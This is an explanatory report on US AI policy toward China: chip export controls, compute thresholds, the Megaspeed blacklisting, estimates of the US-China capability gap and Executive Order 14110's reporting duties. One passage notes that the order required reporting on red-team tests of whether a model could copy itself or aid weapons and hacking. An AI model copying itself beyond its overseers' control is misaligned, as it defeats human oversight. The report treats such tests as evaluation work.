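# US restraint on rivals and restraint on itself in AI policy

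## What counts as restraining rivals and restraining oneself?

The United States leads in artificial intelligence (AI). Its companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable systems and have the most computing power. China comes second, with developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. Since October 2022 the US government has tried to slow Chinese progress by controlling which chips Chinese companies can buy. It has asked much less of US developers. In January 2025 President Donald Trump revoked the only federal requirement that they report their largest projects, and three weeks later his administration declined to sign an international declaration on AI at a summit in Paris.

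Restraint on rivals is a measure that one state takes to slow or limit another state's AI development. The standard example is the export controls of October 2022, which stopped companies from selling the most advanced AI chips to China without a license. Self-restraint is a limit or duty that a state places on its own developers or on itself, such as the reporting duty in Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023. Mutual restraint is a limit that two or more states accept together. In November 2024, for instance, Biden and President Xi Jinping of China agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

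A single measure can restrain two parties. Chip controls target China, but the companies they restrict are mostly American. They count as restraint on rivals because Washington adopted them to slow Chinese AI, accepting that they would also harm American sellers.

### The measures in order

Most of the export measures below come from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls.

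| Date | Measure | Kind of restraint |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS controls on advanced chips for China | On rivals, added |
| October 2023 | Wider BIS chip controls | On rivals, added |
| October 2023 | Executive Order 14110 | Self-restraint, added |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule | On rivals and third countries, added |
| January 2025 | Revocation of Executive Order 14110 | Self-restraint, removed |
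| February 2025 | US refusal to sign the Paris declaration | Joint commitment, declined |
| May 2025 | BIS decision to drop the AI Diffusion Rule | On rivals and third countries, removed |
| July 2025 | AI Action Plan | Both kinds, revised |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for some chip sales to China | On rivals, loosened |
| November 2026 | Tighter rules on data centers that lend computing power to Chinese entities | On rivals, added |

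### Why chips are the point of control

Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI systems. To train a model, a developer feeds text and other data through a program that contains billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and corrects the weights slightly after each batch. The total number of arithmetic operations is a rough measure of the size of a training effort. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-5, its flagship model of August 2025. Epoch labels that number speculative because OpenAI has not published one. It estimates that Moonshot AI used 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, about an eleventh as many, to train Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. Running a finished model also takes compute, so a country short of chips serves fewer users and tries out fewer ideas.

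Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that a shortage of advanced chips and memory holds China back, and that the advantages it is often said to have in electricity, data and researchers do not make up for this. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and power is of little use to AI without processors. Chinese and American laboratories train largely on the same, mostly Western, internet, and only about 1.1 percent of web content is in Chinese. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times as much computing power as China.

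Chips are also easier to regulate than ideas or model weights. Ideas spread through published papers and people who change jobs, and weights are easy to copy. A chip is a physical object that only a handful of companies can design and manufacture, most of them in the United States or allied countries.

Whether the controls achieve much is a separate dispute. Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, is sceptical. In The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026), he says that Chinese researchers have learned to tune their models to domestic hardware, and that their gains raise doubts about the usefulness of the restrictions. The two positions are partly compatible, because China's sixteenfold disadvantage in compute has not produced a sixteenfold disadvantage in results but may still be the main reason it trails.

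### Five tests

Measures as different as a sales ban and a summit text need some common questions before anyone can compare them. Five will do:

- Whom does the measure bind? The party with the legal obligation may not be the party the measure targets.
- Who pays for it, in money, time or lost capability?
- Can anyone enforce it, and with what penalty?
- Can the government, or another state, verify that people comply?
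- Who can reverse it, and how easily?

A chip control legally binds the seller but not the Chinese buyer, who also has no say in it. A company that ships a controlled chip to China without a license breaks American law. The buyer goes without the chip, and the seller loses the sale. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the design of AI chips, reported a $4.5 billion charge in one quarter of 2025 after Washington required licenses for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market.

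Export controls are enforceable, since BIS can fine companies and prosecutors can bring criminal charges against smugglers, but compliance is harder to verify. Chips are small, and a buyer in a third country can resell them or keep them and rent out their computing power over the internet. Commerce has targeted these rentals, as Ahmed (2026) reported in late November in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. An administration can also loosen its own export rules without asking Congress or Beijing, as BIS did in January 2026.

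The reporting duty applied only to American developers. It took staff time and made them disclose some information they would have kept secret, but it kept no model off the market. Officials could only partly check a developer's report because most of what they knew about a training run came from the developer, although a run large enough to require a report needs a data center that is hard to hide. A president reversed the duty with one signature.

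The Paris declaration fails nearly every test. It listed shared aims for AI but contained no obligation that a signatory could break, so it bound no one, required no sacrifice and left nothing to inspect. A signatory that later changed its mind could ignore it.

These three are therefore not directly comparable, because a chip control denies its target something, a reporting duty makes a company disclose something, and a declaration binds nobody. Together they don't show that Washington imposes on China what it refuses for itself. The domestic counterpart of a chip control would be a cap on the compute American developers may use, which Executive Order 14110 did not contain. Trump gave up a source of information when he revoked the order in January 2025, and the refusal to sign in Paris gave up less than that. Still, the strongest instrument Washington has adopted restricts other countries,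 and the federal measure it adopted for its own developers was mild even before its repeal.

### How large the American lead is

Americans debating AI policy treat the lead over China as the limit on how much the United States can restrain itself. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, put the lead at "six to nine months" and concluded that every month counts. When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, none had a clear answer. Knowing the size of the lead would not settle that question, but estimates in months appear in nearly every argument about restraint, so it matters how people arrive at them.

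The usual way to measure how far a Chinese model trails American ones is to find the American model that performs about equally well and count the months between their releases. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models and was formerly the US AI Safety Institute, did this for DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI (2026) ran nine benchmarks, or standard tests, in cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then fitted a statistical model that schools use for exams. Each AI model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance of success is σ(θ − δ), where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 as ability increases relative to difficulty. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5 had more than ten times DeepSeek's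 odds. The closest match to DeepSeek V4 Pro was GPT-5, which was released about eight months earlier.

DeepSeek's own results imply a lag of only about two months. The difference comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek's model nearly matched the best American models on public tests of scientific knowledge and mathematics, but on PortBench, an unpublished software test that CAISI built, it scored 44 percent against 78 for GPT-5.5. Developers can tune a model to a public test, which is a reason to trust the unpublished ones more. CAISI also chose its tests before it saw any results. But CAISI has an interest in the outcome. According to NIST, its parent agency, Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and its work serves an effort to advance American leadership.

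An independent comparison by Epoch AI produced a similar estimate. Using an index that combines many benchmarks, Epoch found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The analysis covers models only up to about the end of 2025.

Epoch AI's newer estimate, published by Edwards and Emberson in May 2026, instead compares open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run, with closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's servers. For each day from January to late May 2026, they took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag since that date averaged four months, or six if the open model must score higher than the model it is catching.

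The comparison between open and closed models only partly matches the one between China and the United States. They overlap because most of the strongest open models of 2026 are Chinese, but OpenAI has released open weights for an American model, gpt-oss-120b, and Alibaba offers some of its Qwen models only through its own service. The authors add that four months may be too low an estimate of the gap between open and closed models, since open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed laboratories sometimes hold back their best systems. The analysis *How far behind are open models?* also finds that public benchmarks understate the gap, by almost a factor of two.

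For cyberattack skills, the best evidence is a July 2026 study by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a British government body. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 70 short tasks and a set of simulated networks. One of the network tests was a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched a model four months older on the short tasks and one almost seven months older on the networks. In 2025 the institute had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months. Its researchers warn against applying the result to other capabilities, and they do not claim that open models will soon repeat the jump that two closed American models made in April 2026.

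That caution looks justified. In the same month, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported how Moonshot AI's newest model did on the same corporate network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the most capable American models. When the testers asked it to turn known software flaws into working attacks, it gained full control of the target in none of 41 attempts, while the American models did so in 20 on average. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the comparison shows what the models can do, not what the public can get from them. They also call the results preliminary. Using a different index, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places Z.ai's later GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind.

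Reports of near parity give the gap in percentages instead of months. According to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), Stanford University's AI Index put the gap between the top models at 2.7 percent. Lea's October figure was 3 percent, from LiveBench, a benchmark on which DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4. Yet Ahmed reported in November that the top American model had 65 points on the Artificial Analysis index and the top Chinese model 47. The percentage depends heavily on how hard the test is, because easy tests make models look equal. In CAISI's results, the same two models, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, are 3 points apart on one mathematics contest and 34 apart on PortBench.

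The broad comparisons give the better estimate of China's lag, around six to eight months. They don't count price, on which China often leads. UK AISI estimated that a long run on its simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's models and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The comparisons also don't show how Chinese developers keep up. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) claims that much of China's apparent progress rests on distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's answers, in this case those of American models. The committee was arguing for penalties on distillation, and its claim is imprecise. But if the claim is even partly right, Chinese developers would be more than about seven months behind without that help.

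## How far have US chip export controls tightened?

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that US export policy had previously aimed to keep the country a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in key technologies. He said it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips. Three weeks later BIS published its first controls on AI chips for China.

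The rules since then have not moved steadily toward that aim. Until January 2025, each new rule closed gaps in the earlier ones. The Trump administration then abandoned the broadest rule, banned a chip made for the Chinese market and allowed it again about three months later, and suspended another rule as part of a trade truce. It later offered licenses for a chip almost seven times as fast as the one it had banned, then tightened the rules again in November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a clear long-term trend in which BIS has expanded the controls "in fits and starts." This is true of the routes to computing power that the rules cover, but less so of the chips themselves, because the fastest chip that a Chinese company can hope to buy legally is faster now than it was in 2024.

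### How the rules measure a chip

The October 2022 rule restricted both chips and the means of making them. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Comments to BIS on October 2022 IFR* (2023), written for American chipmakers, describes the rule's purpose as limiting the development and production in China of certain semiconductors and the equipment used to make them. The rule also barred Americans without a license from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips.

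BIS required a license for AI chips that scored at least 4,800 on a measure of arithmetic speed and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 and H100 met both conditions. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which matched their arithmetic speed but exchanged data more slowly, so it could legally sell them to China. Slower data exchange hampers training, where thousands of chips must constantly share results, but engineers can partly work around it. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

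BIS closed that gap a year later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the test of data links and relied on arithmetic speed, which it called total processing performance (TPP), together with performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip. The formula for TPP is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the maximum number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions, that the chip can do per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total, and most of the arithmetic in an AI model takes this form. The factor of 2 counts the multiplication and the addition separately. Bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. Many chips do twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so multiplying by the bit length gives these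 chips the same score for both.

The H100 can do 494.75 trillion multiply-accumulate operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 494.75 × 16 = 15,832, more than three times the 4,800 threshold at which a chip needs a license regardless of its density. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, does 74 trillion, so its TPP is 2 × 74 × 16 = 2,368. BIS had set another threshold at 2,400 for chips of moderate density, and Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just below it.

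Total processing performance (TPP) does not measure how fast a chip reads its memory. That speed often limits how quickly a finished model can answer users, because the chip has to wait for data before it can do the arithmetic. The H20 reads its memory at about 4 terabytes per second, compared with 3.35 for the H100, so it was rather good for serving users even though it was weak for training.

In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its controls to some high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment. High-bandwidth memory consists of stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data, and very few companies can make it. The new controls made it harder for Chinese companies to build substitutes for Nvidia's products. On the same day, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024),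 BIS added 140 organizations to the Entity List, a register of foreign companies that nobody may ship controlled American goods to without a license.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

By then the chips were reaching Chinese companies through other countries. The October 2023 rule had required a license for sales to any company headquartered in China, wherever its offices were, but a company in Malaysia or Singapore with no formal Chinese parent could still buy chips and resell them or rent them out. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded with the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, published on January 15, 2025, five days before Biden left office.

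The AI diffusion rule sorted the world into three tiers. The top tier had easy access to chips and covered 18 destinations, listed by JD Supra, including Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. Sales remained almost entirely closed to the bottom tier, made up of China, 21 other countries under US arms embargoes, and Macau. Everyone else fell into the middle tier. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* gives the quota for each middle-tier country as 790 million TPP (total processing performance). That is about 50,000 chips at the H100's TPP. A government that reached an agreement with Washington could double its quota.

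The rule also required a license to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but it exempted open weights. Unlike the chip rules, this control would have limited what American AI developers could do with their own models, so it was partly self-restraint as well as restraint on rivals.

Countries in the middle tier faced quotas only because chips might leak from them to China. Several of them objected, as did Nvidia and other sellers. In May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were to take effect, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement.

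The replacement took eighteen months. The old rule's text stayed in the regulations during that time, and exporters were unsure which parts still applied because some repeated earlier requirements. BIS settled one such question on May 31, 2026, when it confirmed that the 2023 license requirement still covered the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). The May 2025 decision therefore removed the quotas and the control on weights but did not return policy to where it stood before 2022, because the controls on China remained.

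### Bans, truces and a share of the revenue

In April 2025, a month before dropping the AI Diffusion Rule, the administration told Nvidia that it would need a license to sell its H20 chip to China. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge on unsold stock and purchase commitments, and estimated that it would lose $8 billion in sales the following quarter. In July the administration said it would grant the licenses after all. In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to pay the US government 15 percent of their revenue from such chips in China.

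The payment was legally questionable because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 law that BIS relies on, forbids fees for license applications. It also changed the reason for the license. A payment to the Treasury does not reduce any threat the H20 poses to national security, and if the chip poses no threat, there was little reason to ban it in April.

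The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened controls again at the end of September 2025 with the affiliates rule. The Entity List restricts only the companies named on it, so a listed company could avoid these restrictions by setting up a subsidiary with a new name. The affiliates rule extended the same restrictions to any company at least 50 percent owned by listed companies. China responded with controls on rare earths, the metals used in magnets, motors and many electronics. Trump and Xi agreed to a truce in Busan, South Korea, on October 30, 2025, and in November BIS suspended the rule for a year. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to January 10, 2027. The rule will return after that date unless BIS acts again. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027*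 (2026) notes that the truce expires on the same day, and that Washington had agreed to suspend its rule in exchange for Beijing suspending its rare-earth controls.

The largest loosening came in January 2026 and concerned Nvidia's H200, which has the same total processing performance (TPP) as the H100 but faster memory. Trump had announced in December that Nvidia could sell it to China if the United States received 25 percent of the sales. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial, under which officials refuse applications unless there is a special reason to grant them, with case-by-case review, in which they judge each application on stated conditions. A chip is eligible for this review if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The bureau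 gave as examples the H200 and AMD's MI325X, whose TPP of 20,919 is just under the limit.

An exporter may ship to China no more than half the volume of a product that it ships to American customers. The buyer must screen its own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export. Nvidia has most of its chips made in Taiwan, so those bound for China must first enter the United States for testing, and the government collects its 25 percent as a tariff when they arrive. Using an import tariff avoids the constitutional objection to the 15 percent deal.

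Before April 2025, the fastest Nvidia AI chip that a Chinese company could buy without a license scored 2,368. From January 2026, it could apply for one that scored 15,832. In February 2026, Nvidia told investors that Washington had approved small amounts of H200s for Chinese customers, but that it had not yet earned any revenue from them. This was partly because Chinese authorities discouraged purchases. The January rule therefore loosened American policy much more than it raised China's supply of chips, at least in its first weeks.

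Two further steps in 2026 also favored looser controls. In March the Commerce Department withdrew a draft rule for a new global licensing system for AI chips. In July the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) amended its regulations to give the United Arab Emirates, a large buyer of American chips, more favorable treatment. BIS added no company to the Entity List between October 2025 and late November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026), although it had added 140 in a single day in December 2024. Washington held off listing DeepSeek and the Chinese memory maker CXMT.

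### Renting instead of buying

A Chinese company that cannot buy an AI chip may still be able to rent time on one in Malaysia and receive the trained model. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand joined the top ten importers of AI chips as controls tightened.

BIS had treated this trade as mostly outside its powers. Its published guidance was that a company providing computing capacity ships no goods, software or technology to the user, so the export rules do not apply to the service (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

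On November 16, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed course with a rule that took effect three days later. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to send advanced chips to any data center abroad if the exporter knows that the center provides, or will provide, a significant volume of compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or the other countries under US arms embargoes. A significant volume is more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance), summed over all the chips that serve those customers. Officials review license applications case by case.

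Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives 757.96, so the 758th H100 takes a data center over the line. Newer chips reach it sooner, as the calculations in National Law Review show:

| Chip | TPP | Below the January 2026 ceiling of 21,000? | Chips needed to pass 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | Yes | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | Yes | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | No | 334 |
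| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | No | 223 |

A cluster of 758 H100s is small by the standards of AI developers. At full rated speed, it does about 6.5 × 10²² operations a day. It would need about 90 days to match Epoch AI's estimate of the training compute for Kimi K2.5, and almost three years to match its estimate for GPT-5. Real training runs use well under the rated speed, so they would take longer. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s for V3, which total about 32 million TPP, so a foreign data center renting out a cluster of that size would need a license today.

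An operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting one cluster between two buildings, because BIS adds up "linked" data centers that share work over a network. It does not add up unlinked centers, but training one large model across them is hard. A company can still run a finished model on many small unlinked centers by dividing its users among them. The threshold should therefore hinder training more than everyday use.

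The rule puts most of the work on sellers. An exporter, such as Nvidia or a server maker, must collect evidence of how the data center checks its customers, including for Chinese ownership. If the center refuses or cannot answer, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of the forbidden use, unless the exporter resolves the doubt before shipping. A center that has already rented large amounts of compute to Chinese companies has until February 17, 2027, 90 days after November 19, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions."

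The rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, unless the recipient has an American parent company and the exporter files reports. Chinese designers will find it harder to have advanced chips made at foreign factories. BIS also formally removed the AI Diffusion Rule, including its worldwide license requirement and, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes, its control on model weights. The Diffusion Rule's middle tier included many more countries than the five named here.

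The rule has sizable gaps. It does not cover data centers inside the United States, because chips installed there are not exported, so it does not stop a Chinese company from renting compute there. It also exempts systems used only to recommend products or content, such as those of online shops and social media companies. The operator must report that use to BIS, but the same chips can train a language model, and BIS would have trouble telling from outside whether a data center was doing that instead.

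BIS also claims that some of these rentals were already illegal. The 2023 rule covered chips "for an entity" headquartered in China, and BIS now interprets that phrase to include a Chinese company that remotely uses more than half of a data center's capacity. It advises companies that broke the rule under this interpretation to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past arrangements contestable. The objection is strong because BIS had advised for years that renting out capacity was not an export. BIS had also supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access, which it would hardly have needed if it already had that authority.

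That bill, the Remote Access Security Act, passed the House of Representatives in January 2026 with large majorities in both parties, but it had not become law when BIS published its rule. The AI OVERWATCH Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved, also in January 2026, would let Congress review and block large sales of AI chips to China, much as it can with arms sales. The Chip Security Act would require a way of checking where exported chips are, so that BIS could detect when a server sold to Singapore ends up in Shenzhen. The MATCH Act, a 2026 bill, is meant to bring allies such as the Netherlands and Japan into line with American limits on chipmaking equipment, because buyers refused by one country's suppliers can turn to another's. Any of these bills that Congress has not passed when its term ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

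### The Megaspeed affair

In its press release on the November rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Agencies rarely say that others wrote their regulations, and WilmerHale's lawyers take the wording as a sign of disagreement inside the government about whether to issue the rule.

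The disagreement concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that split off from a Chinese gaming business in 2023. From then until November 2025, Megaspeed and its affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, more than any other buyer in Southeast Asia, according to Bloomberg figures cited in Head Topics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions*. At roughly $40,000 per processor, including its share of a server, that would be about 115,000 processors, or about 150 times the number of H100s at which the new rule begins to apply.

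US authorities began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 on suspicion that it was diverting chips to China. Commerce asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company a month later, according to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments reported in Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). But Commerce did not put Megaspeed on the Entity List. White House and intelligence officials had pressed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to act since the autumn of 2025, according to Axios reporting summarized in IBTimes UK's *Scott Bessent Reportedly Presses Lutnick Over Nvidia Customer*. People familiar with the discussions said he resisted because a listing could worsen trade tensions with China. In May 2026, shortly before Trump traveled to China, Secretary of State Marco Rubio reportedly sent Lutnick a memo setting out the security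 concerns.

The dispute became public in November 2026, when the press reported a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials reportedly suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. China calls the suspicion groundless. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly challenged Lutnick about Megaspeed in the White House Situation Room, but the Commerce Department denies that the exchange took place. A week later Bessent repeated his complaint on television. Rogelberg (2026), in *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'*, reports his claim that Treasury, Defense and State had all favored blacklisting the company but that only Commerce could do it.

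On November 23, a week after the new rule appeared, Commerce added Megaspeed and six linked companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List, with a presumption of denial for export licenses. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says inspections by BIS, the Malaysian authorities and Nvidia found no evidence of illegal transfers, though none of the three has publicly confirmed this. Malaysia's trade minister said his ministry had received no evidence that Megaspeed's subsidiary broke Malaysian law. The Singapore police, who are investigating the company, noted that Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls.

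If the reports about Lutnick are accurate, for at least a year the government had the legal power to restrict Megaspeed but chose not to, for the sake of trade with China. That fits the suspension of the affiliates rule, which was an explicit exchange. Officials also disagreed about what the policy was. In the interview reported in Hindustan Times' *Scott Bessent blames Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department for delay*, Bessent said Trump had made it clear that China should get no Nvidia chips better than the A100. Ten months earlier, BIS had offered licenses for the H200, which scores more than three times as high as the A100.

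### Have the controls slowed China?

The best evidence that the controls work is that the United States has roughly 16 times as much compute as China, by 80,000 Hours' estimate. China's own factories have not made up the difference, in part because the Netherlands, under American pressure, has never allowed the most advanced chipmaking machines to be exported to China. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Chinese developers have also complained about the shortage. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

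Some of that gap would exist without any controls, because American cloud companies spend far more on data centers than Chinese ones do. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much compute China would have if Nvidia had been free to sell, so the figure of 16 measures the gap but not how much of it is due to BIS. Huang has said, in arguing against the controls, that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for advanced chips fell from 95 percent to zero. A loss that large is also evidence that the controls prevented many sales.

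Smuggling offsets part of the controls' effect. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of about 140,000. In December 2025, on the same day that Trump said Nvidia could sell H200s to China, the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. More recently, Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reported that Nvidia's B300, which is well above any ceiling for sales to China, had turned up in a data center that China Telecom uses.

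Rented compute is even harder to count, because renting was not clearly illegal and nobody had to report it. The available evidence suggests the amount was large. Megaspeed alone bought billions of dollars of hardware, and in early November 2026 Nvidia told data center operators that at least 51 percent of their business had to come from customers outside China. Estimates of China's compute that count only chips inside the country leave out rented compute and therefore overstate what the controls achieved.

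Critics also argue that four years of controls have not opened a large gap, since Chinese models still trail American ones by only about six to eight months. Meanwhile, Chinese chipmakers have gained a protected home market because their customers can't rely on Nvidia supplies that Washington may cut off at a few weeks' notice. The strongest objection to imposing and then reversing bans is that the ban gives Chinese companies a reason to invest in domestic chips, and the reversal gives them American chips to use while they wait.

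Supporters of the controls reply that the policy has never been tried in a strict form. DeepSeek trained V3 on chips it could buy legally because of the gap in the 2022 rule. There was no working rule on remote access for a year and a half after May 2025, and BIS listed no new companies for over a year. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, made the same point when he welcomed the November rule, saying it closed loopholes that China had been exploiting "for years" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). There is also a delay between buying chips and releasing models. Developers use a chip for several years, and Chinese laboratories did much of their training in 2025 and 2026 on hardware they had bought or rented before the gaps closed.

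This reply is partly fair, but it can excuse any result, because controls on goods this small and valuable will always leak. The evidence supports narrower claims than either side makes. The controls have made compute scarcer and more expensive for Chinese developers, but there is little evidence that they have put the best Chinese models more than a few months further behind, and none yet of the ever larger lead that Sullivan asked for. BIS's decisions on the first applications under the November rule will affect that lead more than the threshold itself, because officials who judge case by case can approve as many as they like. Data centers must have those decisions by mid-February 2027.

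## What did Executive Order 14110 require, and what binds American developers now?

On October 30, 2023, about two weeks after BIS closed the gap in its first chip rule, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development of AI. Most of the order told federal agencies what to study or write. Section 4.2 placed duties on companies, and people usually mean this section when they say that the United States once regulated its AI developers and then stopped.

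### What companies had to report

Section 4.2 of the order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from two groups (Federal Register, 2023). The first was companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models." The order defined these as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of weights that could do well at tasks posing a serious security risk, such as helping to design weapons or breaking into computer systems. The second was anyone who acquired, built or owned a very large computing cluster, meaning a set of linked machines in one data center.

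Model developers had to keep the government informed about:

- their current and planned training, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the weights of their models, and how they kept those weights secure;
- the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model do harmful things, and what the company had done to make the model safer.

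Cluster owners had to report where their clusters were and how much computing power each one had.

The red-team duty was narrow. Until the standards agency NIST wrote its planned guidance on testing, companies had to report to the government the results of any tests they had run in a few areas, including whether a model made biological weapons easier to get, whether it could find and exploit software flaws, and whether it could copy itself. A company that had run no such tests had no results to report. The order set no score that a model had to reach, no cap on compute and no waiting period before release. Section 4.2 gave officials no power to stop training or keep a model off the market, even if a report alarmed them.

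Congress had passed no law on the subject, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defense. The Mercatus Center at George Mason University criticized the use of a Cold War defense law for an order driven by broad worries about societal harms, such as algorithmic discrimination and lost jobs. That objection is stronger against the order as a whole than against section 4.2, which mostly concerned weapons, hacking and the theft of model weights.

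Section 4.2 also told Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign person who rented their machines to train a large model that might help with cyberattacks. Commerce proposed such a rule in January 2024 but had not finished it when Biden left office. The rule would have given officials some information about Chinese companies that rent computing power inside the United States. The November 2026 rule on remote access does not cover such rentals.

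### The 10²⁶ threshold

A training-compute threshold is a number of computing operations used to train a model, above which a legal duty applies. Section 4.2 set two of them, plus a limit for clusters, and all three were to apply until Commerce defined its own:

- 10²⁶ operations for models in general;
- 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA;
- 10²⁰ operations per second, at the theoretical maximum, for a cluster in one data center whose machines exchange data at more than 100 gigabits per second.

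Nvidia's H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Assume that a real training run reaches 35 percent of that speed, a rate known as utilization. A cluster of 100,000 H100s then does

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 = 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations per second

and crosses the threshold after

10²⁶ ÷ (3.5 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 2.86 million seconds, or about 33 days.

A cluster of 25,000 chips would need about 132 days. At roughly $40,000 per chip, a 100,000-chip cluster costs about $4 billion, so few companies could reach the training threshold in a month. A cluster that large would also be right at the order's threshold for computing clusters, since 100,000 chips at 10¹⁵ operations per second each total 10²⁰.

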